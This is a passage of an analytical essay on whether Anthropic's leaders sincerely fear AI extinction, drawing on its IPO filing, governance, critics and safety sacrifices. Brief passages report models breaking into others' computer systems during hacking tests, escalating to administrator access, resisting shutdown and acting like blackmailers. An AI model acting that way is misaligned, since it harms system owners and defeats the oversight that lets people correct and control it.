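The risk factors run to 69,800 words by Axios's count, which would take nearly five hours to read. Meta's ran to 15,600 when it went public in 2012, but prospectuses were shorter then. Quantinuum's ran to 50,400, even though nobody expects the quantum computers it makes to cause human extinction.

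Anthropic devoted much of the section to ordinary business problems. Ortutay mentions the difficulty of keeping important staff, local opposition to data centers and reliance on a few large customers. Others include the company's dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. The section's length is therefore a sign of a complicated company with thorough lawyers, and it doesn't show how worried anybody is about extinction.

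The accounts of past events are more informative. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models got into other people's computer systems without permission during tests of their hacking ability. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also disclosed that its models had tried to resist shutdown and had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Its most capable models, it said, could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

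The law encourages companies to disclose real incidents, so these passages aren't strong evidence of unusual candor. But they do make it harder to argue that Anthropic left the bad news in its essays out of what it told investors.

### The same danger, four audiences

On 19 November, Amodei rang the opening bell at the Nasdaq and said in a short speech that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its AI, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that the company "will not bend to either business nor political pressure", according to DMNews.

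Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, described the company's message to investors very differently. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders warn in public about recursive self-improvement, but "in private, they are pedal to the metal", boasting to prospective investors that such self-improvement is their "competitive advantage".

| Where | Main audience | The danger | Slowing down |
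|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | Governments and the public | Agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months; loss of control; bioterrorism | Developers should slow down together; Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own |
| Prospectus | Investors and their lawyers | "Concerns have been raised" about existential risk if safeguards are missing | Frequent new models are "inherent" to staying at the frontier |
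| Investor pitch, as Tegmark describes it | Prospective investors | Not part of his account | Self-improvement is a "competitive advantage" |
| Opening-bell speech | Shareholders, staff and the press | AI must be safe and stay under human control | Anthropic will take as long as it needs |

The third row is the weakest evidence because it comes from a critic, but it fits the filing fairly well. In the September draft, Anthropic wrote that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, and that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. The Straits Times pointed out that the company had released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay on pacing.

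A company could keep its word on pacing and still release many models, if each were only slightly better than the last. But investors reading the draft would have learned that Anthropic's revenue depends on new models, and would have had little reason to expect long gaps between releases.

### Whether the filing plays down the danger

Mowshowitz (2026), one of the few commentators to read the filing closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing played down the danger "quite a lot" because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. He also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that it had made recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan.

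He is right about extinction, because the sentence about it is vaguer than anything Amodei or Hubinger wrote that autumn. He seems less right about nearer dangers. Anthropic told investors that its product had broken into strangers' computers, which few companies would disclose. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic accident.

The vague sentence also has a fairly innocent explanation. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, who presumably disagree about the chance of extinction, and a filing has to state the company's position. "We believe there is a 25 per cent chance" might not be true of such a company, whereas "Concerns have been raised within our organization" is. But the lawyers could have cited the chief executive's published estimate, which would have been just as true and much more useful.

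Mowshowitz's second conclusion, about slowing down, fits what Anthropic told everyone else. In his September essay, the only step Amodei promised to take alone was to admit evaluators, and the company's safety policy makes delays depend on competitors. An investor who had read all three would have found the same position in each. The opening-bell speech is the exception, because its pledge, as DMNews quotes it, does not depend on what rivals do.

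If Amodei meant what he said there, he went further than the filing did. Promising shareholders a delay took some courage, since they generally dislike delays. But they had already paid for their shares, and he alone would judge when he had enough "confidence". A clearer test of his sincerity would be whether Anthropic releases a model over the objections of its embedded evaluators.

The third conclusion matters most. Mowshowitz describes the business plan as "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On 2 November, the company updated the filing to say that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Less than a month later, Amodei asked for a law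 to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Someone could hold both positions honestly. A company may need self-improving AI to survive while its rivals have it, and still prefer a law that stops everybody, just as a cyclist who takes drugs because the others do might welcome better drug tests. But investors had just bought shares in a company that planned to make AI improve itself, and its chief executive was now asking the government to limit that. Such a law would reduce the plan's value, which makes his November proposal a little more credible. The effect is small because his competitors would have to obey the same law.

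### Tegmark's charge

"In private" is the weakest part of Tegmark's accusation. He made it on the day of the IPO, when anybody could already read about Anthropic's dependence on self-improvement in the prospectus. In June, the company had also published figures on how much of its code Claude wrote. Both its warning and its plan were public. Tegmark has a stronger case when he says that the two don't fit together well.

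He had also signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which the Center for AI Safety published the day before trading began. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". The center also published the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new statement's signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, a co-founder of xAI and a leader of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. They agree on very little else, and a few have competing businesses.

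Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Evidence that Amodei is sincere doesn't rule out this kind of self-deception.

Some researchers who worry about AI were harsher. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

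Anthropic's spokesperson repeated the company's "race to the top" argument to Nolan. The founders made a similar case in a letter to prospective shareholders, writing that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good". These are reasons for a careful company to exist, but they don't address Tegmark's question of how a company that fears self-improving AI can also depend on it.

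Anthropic's best answer is the one about competition, but it is awkward to give to shareholders. The company would have to say that its business plan is dangerous, that it is following the plan because others would do the same anyway, and that it hopes the government will stop them all.

### Warren's letter

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was more concerned about the people who would own the shares. She wrote to Amodei on 27 October, the day after Anthropic filed, and called for "greater scrutiny" of the risks before the company went public, according to DMNews. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant* (2026) quotes her warning that the company could leave "Americans Holding the Bag".

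She asked whether the company's safety controls were keeping up with its models and how the money from the IPO would affect the risks, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. She also asked which spending commitments Anthropic couldn't cancel, and how much of its growth came from customers that weren't also its investors or lenders. She requested answers by 3 November.

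On 18 November, Warren wrote on X that the company "fails to answer for" the threats to retirement savings and the financial system. The sale went ahead the next day.

Warren's concern about retirement savings is also relevant to the argument about consent. Funds that track a share index have to buy a very large company once it joins the index, so many people will own part of Anthropic through their pensions without having chosen to. The prospectus warned investors at great length, but many of these people will never read it.

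Other politicians had the opposite complaint. According to *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026), Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei in early October of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing". David Sacks, who had spent years calling the warnings a political tactic, said after Coxon resigned that the IPO "must be paused" until somebody had investigated the claims. Anthropic would have struggled to word a prospectus that satisfied Warren, Moreno and Sacks.

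### Whether the approaching sale changed the message

Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus on 1 June, and OpenAI filed the same month. If plans to sell shares shaped what AI leaders said, we would expect these two companies to have changed their message more than Google, which has been listed since 2004.

| Company | Stock market | Before June 2026 | June to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Filed in June, listed in November | Amodei would prefer a pause that everyone joined | Conditional pause in June, pacing in September, a law with speed limits in November |
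| OpenAI | Filed in June, then postponed | Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction | A way to slow development together in June, pacing in July and September |
| Google | Listed for two decades | Hassabis thought he would support a pause if everyone joined | Called Amodei's direction correct in September |
| SpaceX | Listed in June | Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause | Wrote "Dario is right" in September |

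By mid-September, the leaders of all four companies had supported some kind of slowdown, whether their company was about to sell shares, had just sold them or had no plans to. This suggests that something they had in common, such as the attack on Hugging Face, mattered more than the IPO. But Anthropic and OpenAI spoke first and most often, and the other two leaders were replying to Amodei, which takes much less effort than writing an essay.

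Google is also a less independent comparison than it looks. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Google owns shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud services. SpaceX is both a competitor of Anthropic and one of its large customers. Both companies would be somewhat affected if Anthropic's IPO went badly.

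SpaceX's prospectus makes a better comparison, because Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20 per cent. Yet Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in a prospectus, and SpaceX had gone public five months earlier. If SpaceX had no similar warning, then lawyers insist on one less often than in the earlier worked example, where a company whose leaders didn't believe in the danger had a 95 per cent chance of mentioning extinction. If the chance is instead 50 per cent for such a company and 70 per cent for one whose leaders do believe in the danger, the likelihood ratio is 1.4, and Anthropic's warning raises the probability of belief from 67 to 74 per cent, instead of to 68. However, SpaceX mostly sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so its lawyers had less reason to write about AI.

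OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus. Altman called going public "ill-advised" in September, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). If OpenAI lists in 2027 as expected, its risk factors will be worth comparing with Anthropic's, since the two companies sell similar products and their leaders have given similar warnings.

The best evidence that the IPO softened Anthropic's message is a television interview in September, when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had been criticizing Anthropic in particular. Amodei had given a numerical estimate of the danger before, but a chief executive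 preparing to sell shares has lawyers advising him to be careful in interviews. Amodei still warned, in an essay published the same month, that AI agents could take over the whole internet.

The changes to the prospectus suggest the opposite. The phrase about existential risks was already in the draft that Reuters saw in September. Anthropic kept it in October. In November, less than three weeks before the sale, it added the warning that AI might "imminently" speed up Anthropic's research enough to meet the company's own threshold. A company trying to calm investors before setting a price would have preferred to leave that warning out, though its lawyers may have insisted on it.

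On this evidence, the IPO probably affected how bluntly Amodei spoke to particular audiences. It doesn't seem to have made him warn less overall, and we can't tell whether he would have warned as often without it.

### Who could order a slowdown

Unlike the leaders of listed companies, Anthropic's leaders can't easily blame shareholders for decisions they would rather not defend, because they set up the company so that investors have very little power over it.

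Either Amodei or the board can delay a model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance three things. The cover of its filing lists them as the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors who slowed down for safety could cite this duty if shareholders sued. But directors of ordinary companies can usually delay a dangerous product too, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so the public can't use it to make Anthropic stop. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the duty, so Anthropic may have given up some money by keeping it.

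The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board and can remove the directors it chose. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They could appoint directors who wanted to slow down, and those directors could replace Amodei if he refused. Lichtenberg lists four trustees and an empty fifth seat. The four are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good group for overseeing a company, but one without expertise in AI safety. He also says the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust.

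The seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on nearly everything else through a single special share, which pays them nothing. They keep this control even if they give away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares. If most of them can't agree, the special share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's, so ordinary shareholders would decide. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Founder control is common in technology companies, and 41 per cent of all American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of share.

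So public shareholders can't vote out a board that slows down or vote in one that would, and neither can anyone else outside this small group of founders, staff and trustees. Anthropic's decision to keep building is therefore mostly its leaders' own choice, which matters when judging their sincerity. They can still say that stopping would hand the lead to a rival, but not that investors would fire them.

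Investors' money could also restrict them. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing power. That averages about $45 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Some contracts require payment regardless of demand, and missing certain payments could put the company in default on others.

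Anthropic still seems able to afford a short delay. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, which raised another $81.3 billion. Together these would cover more than four years of average payments even with no revenue, and customers would keep paying for existing models during a pause in training. The payments may not be spread evenly, and the company has other bills. But a company that signs contracts this large expects to grow enormously, and it would find a pause of several years much harder to survive than one of several months.

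### What founders and staff own

Each of the seven founders holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company and hold a majority of the votes. They have pledged to give most of this wealth away, but until they do, a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost each of them more than $2 billion on paper.

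Employees also own shares, and *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that they could sell 10 per cent of them on the first day. Insiders usually have to wait several months before selling the rest. An employee with 100,000 shares could have sold 10,000 that day for nearly $1 million. The remaining 90,000, worth about $8.7 million, would still have risen or fallen with the share price.

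Employees probably have the most to lose by speaking frankly now. Before the listing, their shares were hard to sell and nobody knew exactly what they were worth. Now they can see the price every day but can't yet sell most of their shares. An employee who warns about extinction this winter is risking more than one who did so in 2023, so a warning would be better evidence of belief, though silence would be harder to interpret.

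### What the share price can't show

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.76 trillion. By 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, according to Nolan. Investors could have paid the same price if they had believed every word of the warning about extinction, so the price doesn't show that they disbelieved it.

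Suppose a share will be worth *V* if humanity survives, and that the probability of extinction is *e*. An investor can buy the share for a price *P* or keep the money. Nobody can spend money after extinction either, so the comparison is:

value of the share = (1 − *e*) × *V*

value of keeping the money = (1 − *e*) × *P*

The two are equal when *P* = *V*, because *e* cancels out. If *V* is $100, the investor should pay up to $100 whether the chance of extinction is zero or 25 per cent, because refusing to buy the share doesn't protect anyone from the catastrophe.

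A disaster that ruined Anthropic but left everyone else alive would be different, because investors who had kept their money instead of buying shares could still spend it. A 10 per cent chance of such a disaster would lower the price of a $100 share to $90. The share price can therefore reflect the lawsuits, new laws, accidents and slower growth listed in the risk factors without reflecting the risk in the sentence that attracted the most attention.

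This calculation is a simplification. People who expected to die soon might save less and spend more, which would lower the price of most shares and raise interest rates. Interest rates would then be a better indicator of fear of extinction than Anthropic's share price, though many other things affect them too. A more dangerous AI might also be more profitable while it remained under control, so investors who became more frightened could sensibly pay more for shares.

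Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor". For an investor, it is also one of the few risk factors that hardly affect what the shares are worth. Anthropic's shares fell 13 per cent between the opening and the close on their first day, probably not because anyone had learned anything new about the risk of human extinction.

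## What companies have given up for safety, and what they have kept

An investor can buy Anthropic's shares without deciding whether its leaders mean what they say about extinction. Anyone who does want to decide should look at what the companies have sacrificed. They have refused contracts, held back models and let inspectors in, and they gave safety as the reason. Signalling theory explains why such acts can reveal belief better than words can. How much a particular act reveals depends on four questions:

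- What did it cost? The loss has to be large for that company, after subtracting anything it gained in sales or reputation.
- Would the company have done it anyway? A delay is no sign of fear if the model wasn't ready.
- Can outsiders check it? If they can't, a company can claim a sacrifice it never made.
- Can the company reverse it? A promise that the company can drop next month costs little to make today.

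Even an act that does well on all four may have nothing to do with extinction. A company that spends heavily to stop its chatbot giving bad medical advice cares about patients or lawsuits, but may still think talk of AI killing everyone is silly.

### Two military uses

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic was willing to supply the military for other work, but refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

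Anthropic sued in two courts and has won in one. On 27 August a federal judge permanently barred the administration from enforcing measures meant to cut the company off from the government, ruling that they punished it for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate challenge to the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favored regulating AI.

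On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and by 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The contract itself was a small loss, worth at most $100 million a year to a company whose sales were running at about $14 billion a year in February. The blacklisting was a much bigger threat because it could also drive away defense contractors. Pentagon officials had threatened it before Anthropic gave its final answer, so the company knew the risk. In March its finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Anthropic had a reason to give a high figure because it was asking the court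 for help, but it also had to tell investors about the dispute, and it would rather have reassured them. It warned them that it faced "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and that customers might delay purchases.

The refusal also brought some publicity. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios. But few executives would provoke the US government to gain app downloads, and competitors showed that making a deal was easier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Altman said it protected the same two principles, but later admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Musk's xAI had already agreed to any lawful use.

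Outsiders can also be fairly sure that the restrictions were real, because the appeals court noted that they had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. This was one of the court's reasons for ruling against Anthropic. The company could have ended the dispute at any time by accepting the Pentagon's terms. It held out for almost nine months before its IPO, so its refusal is the strongest evidence that its leaders will risk a lot of money for a principle.

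Amodei objected to domestic surveillance as a threat to liberty, and to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models weren't reliable enough. Neither objection was about extinction, and someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could hold both.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not sell the model to the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies and organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first, and offered up to $100 million of free use.

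This can be read as caution. A general release would have given criminals the same ability, and Anthropic gave up sales to most of its customers while defenders worked. In an essay that June, Amodei called the model perhaps the most emblematic example of how powerful and risky AI had become, and argued that it could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

Limiting access to Mythos can equally be read as advertising. Calling a model "too dangerous to sell" makes it sound impressive, and the organizations with early access, which included some of the richest potential customers in the world, would have to pay once their free use ran out. Mythos was also expensive to run, so a company short of computing power might have limited access for a while anyway. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion by the start of June, though its revenue was also growing very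 quickly.

The danger was at least partly real. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It found less clear evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. The review supports the accuracy of the warning more than the sincerity of the motive, because a true warning can also serve as advertising.

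On 9 June, about nine weeks after the restriction began, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. The length of that delay gives a better idea of what the restriction cost the company. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as we would expect if Anthropic had been waiting until it could sell such a model more safely. We would also expect this from a company that wanted publicity from the restriction and then revenue from the release.

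OpenAI had faced the same suspicion in 2019, when Amodei worked there. It withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Critics called this hype. OpenAI then released the model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 now looks harmless, but even a completely sincere company will sometimes be too careful when it holds back a model before knowing how people will use it.

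Anthropic launched Fable 5 five days after publishing its paper favoring a joint pause. The paper didn't promise that Anthropic would stop alone, so the launch broke no commitment. But the company gave up nothing that week to make its call for a pause more believable.

### Whether Anthropic has given up money and its lead

In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". In his November essay, he claimed that the company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

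The claim about revenue holds up fairly well. Besides the Pentagon contract, Anthropic gave up sales to Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, and Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars. A company interested only in short-term sales would have kept those customers, though the decision also had some commercial benefit, because some of the firms compete with Anthropic or could have used Claude's answers to train competing models.

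The claim about its lead is harder to check. The best example is from 2022, when Anthropic had a working version of Claude and chose not to release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the world's most famous AI company. Anthropic didn't offer Claude to the public until the following year. It may have given up an enormous advantage, or it may have had a worse product and too few computers to serve millions of people, and there is no way to test what an earlier release would have done.

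Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious. This seems about right. The known losses come to perhaps a few hundred million dollars, plus whatever the blacklisting has cost in lost customers. Anthropic was taking in about $68 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, so it has kept its competitive position despite giving up a substantial amount of money.

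### Letting inspectors in

In September, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators regardless of what other companies did. In October, Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, the research group he had suggested. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

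So he kept the promise within weeks, and outsiders could see that he had. No law required him to, and it cost little money. But it meant giving up some secrecy, which frontier developers value highly, and it gave strangers the chance to find something embarrassing.

Critics doubt that METR could act on anything it found. Karpf points out that supervisors can sit inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic's evaluators have no such backing. He also asks who pays them. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators earn that much, their money will come from people deeply invested in the company, and if they earn a fifth of it, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the energy company's accounts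 before Enron collapsed in 2001.

Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who thinks METR is too small and not meaningfully independent. Gyges adds that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

METR's defenders can answer the point about money better than the point about power. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting, and could have lost that income by objecting to the accounts. METR has long refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious reason to go easy on a company, but friendship, shared beliefs or the hope of a better-paid job could still influence METR's staff, and, as Karpf notes, AI safety is a very small world.

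The best reply to the objection about power is that an inspector who can't stop a company can still tell everyone else what it is doing. This works only if METR can publish without Anthropic's approval and keeps its access afterwards. Its November finding of faster progress is weak evidence of its independence, because the finding suits Anthropic by supporting Amodei's warnings and giving shareholders good news. A report that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules would be much stronger evidence.

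Amodei has also asked Congress to require every frontier developer to have such evaluators. Anthropic can easily reverse its own arrangement now, but under such a law it could no longer send the evaluators away, which would answer Gyges's main complaint.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

The most direct evidence about slowing down is a delay that Amodei announced in his second essay, on 30 November. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January.

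He also listed smaller steps, described in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters for catching misuse improved, which delayed some launches. It had moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior people. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

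Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rough calculation partly supports him. Anthropic earns about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If the next model would raise sales by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion, plus the revenue from any customers who leave for a rival and never return. The $1.6 billion is a large sum, but only about 2 per cent of a year's revenue.

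The true delay will also be shorter than six weeks, because Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research. Amodei wrote in a footnote that this research would let the company make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch.

Anthropic might have delayed anyway. Technology companies often miss dates for ordinary reasons, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix its 18,000 security problems, since a thief who stole the weights would have the company's most valuable product. But Amodei announced the delay eleven days after the listing. If he had only wanted to impress investors with Anthropic's caution, it would have made more sense to announce the delay before they bought their shares.

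The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that Monday, to $98.85, after dipping below the offer price of $83 the week before. By mid-morning each founder was about $1.8 billion richer on paper. The rise may have had nothing to do with the essay, but it gives no sign that investors minded Anthropic slowing down.

Outsiders can't see when a training run starts, so they have to take Amodei's word for the dates unless the evaluators confirm them. The company can't recover the lost time, whatever it does in January.

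The 14-day wait drew the most criticism. Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days, so his company's wait is less than a quarter of what he considers sensible. He called it an experiment and said it might get longer. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought it almost too small to discuss. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic is six more generations of Claude away from an AI it can't control. Six waits of 14 days would delay that AI by 84 days.

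Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He first understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to about 50. After the second essay, he thought the proposed speed was closer to 85.

His arithmetic fairly measures how much safety the wait adds if nobody learns anything during it. But Amodei argues that researchers can use the time to study a new model before it begins to influence the next one, and two weeks of study could in principle reveal a problem that leads to a much longer stop. The wait is still weak evidence of sincerity, for the reason Häggström gives. Anthropic gives up very little by waiting, and Amodei wants the longer wait only if competitors have to observe it too.

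### The founders' fortunes

In January, Amodei wrote that all seven founders of Anthropic had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At the first day's closing price, keeping the pledge would cost each founder about $18 billion, or about $129 billion in total, far more than any other sacrifice described here.

The pledge is still weak evidence of fear. Several of the founders had connections with effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give away much of their income, and would probably have made a similar promise if they had grown rich in another industry. The pledge isn't legally binding until they transfer the shares. A founder who fulfilled it would still have more than $4 billion, and the founders would still control the company. Musk signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to donate at least half their wealth, in 2012, and Altman signed it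 in 2024, but nobody takes their signatures as proof that they fear AI.

The pledge is evidence against the simplest cynical explanation, that the founders exaggerate the danger to enrich themselves. But it could also make them more eager to build, because someone who expects to spend $18 billion on curing diseases or preventing catastrophes can see every rise in the share price as good for the world. Generous founders can still deceive themselves in the way that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety described.

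### What the other companies have done

OpenAI once made a more ambitious promise than any of Anthropic's. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence and pledged to give it, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Frontier developers compete most fiercely for computing power, so keeping the pledge would have been a large sacrifice. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, said the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that it never received anything close to the promised share.

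Outsiders could not check the promise while the team existed, and OpenAI could drop it without penalty. The people who made it may have meant it, but a pledge of future resources shows little until outsiders can check how much was provided.

OpenAI did pause training after the Hugging Face break-in in July, but Altman said the incident had forced it to. A company whose agents had attacked strangers' computers would probably stop to find out why, even if it had no fear of extinction. OpenAI's postponed IPO, as we have seen, has an equally plausible financial explanation.

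Companies can reverse such sacrifices, as Google did. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It kept that promise for almost seven years, then removed it from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote a post explaining the change, citing global competition for AI leadership. He had reportedly insisted on a ban on military use when he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014.

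Google had also held back its own chatbots before 2023, partly for safety and partly because they could threaten its very profitable search business. Within three months of ChatGPT's release, it had announced a competitor.

Examples of xAI giving up anything comparable are hard to find. Musk gave $10 million to AI safety research in 2015, years before he founded the company. He can't take the money back, but it was a small sum for him. In February 2025, xAI said it would publish a finished safety policy within three months, and it took about six. If we hold SpaceX to the same standard as Anthropic, the only evidence of sincerity is therefore Musk's statements and that donation.

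Anthropic looks good by comparison. This may be partly because it publicises its sacrifices more. If another company quietly decided not to build something, there would be no record of it.

### What nobody has given up

None of the four companies has stopped trying to build more capable models, and their spending plans show that they expect to continue. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for computing, average about $5 billion every six weeks. OpenAI said in late 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but in February 2026 it gave investors a lower target of around $600 billion by 2030. That same month, Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026 alone.

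A company can make a promise credible by limiting its own ability to break it, but these contracts make a future slowdown more expensive. Anthropic's leaders could reply that the same chips can run safety research or serve customers during a pause. That is true for some months, but hardly anyone signs two-decade contracts expecting to pause.

Companies have also kept releasing new models since the September call to slow down. Anthropic released a new Opus in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the month Amodei announced that the company was holding back new frontier releases. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November. Constantin notes that Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's latest leap to self-improvement on 29 November, a day before Amodei asked Congress to limit self-improvement.

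A company can hold back and still release many models, so we can't tell whether it is holding back by counting releases. We would need to know how quickly it could have gone, which only people inside the company can estimate.

### Which danger each act addresses

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is strong evidence that its leaders care about surveillance and weapons, but weak evidence that they fear extinction. If a leader who cared about surveillance and weapons would have refused with probability 0.7, and one who didn't with probability 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 7, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 88. People who take one danger from AI seriously are somewhat more likely to take others seriously, so a leader who feared extinction might have refused with probability 0.45, and one who didn't with probability 0.3. That ratio is only 1.5, which would raise the 67 per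 cent in the running example to 75.

The actions most directly relevant to extinction are those that make sense only if AI might escape human control. Customers and courts can punish a company whose chatbot helps a hacker, so even a cynical company would pay for filters against misuse. But hardly any customer asks how long Anthropic waits before using one model to help build the next, so a cynical company would have little reason to wait, except to impress people who follow the subject closely.

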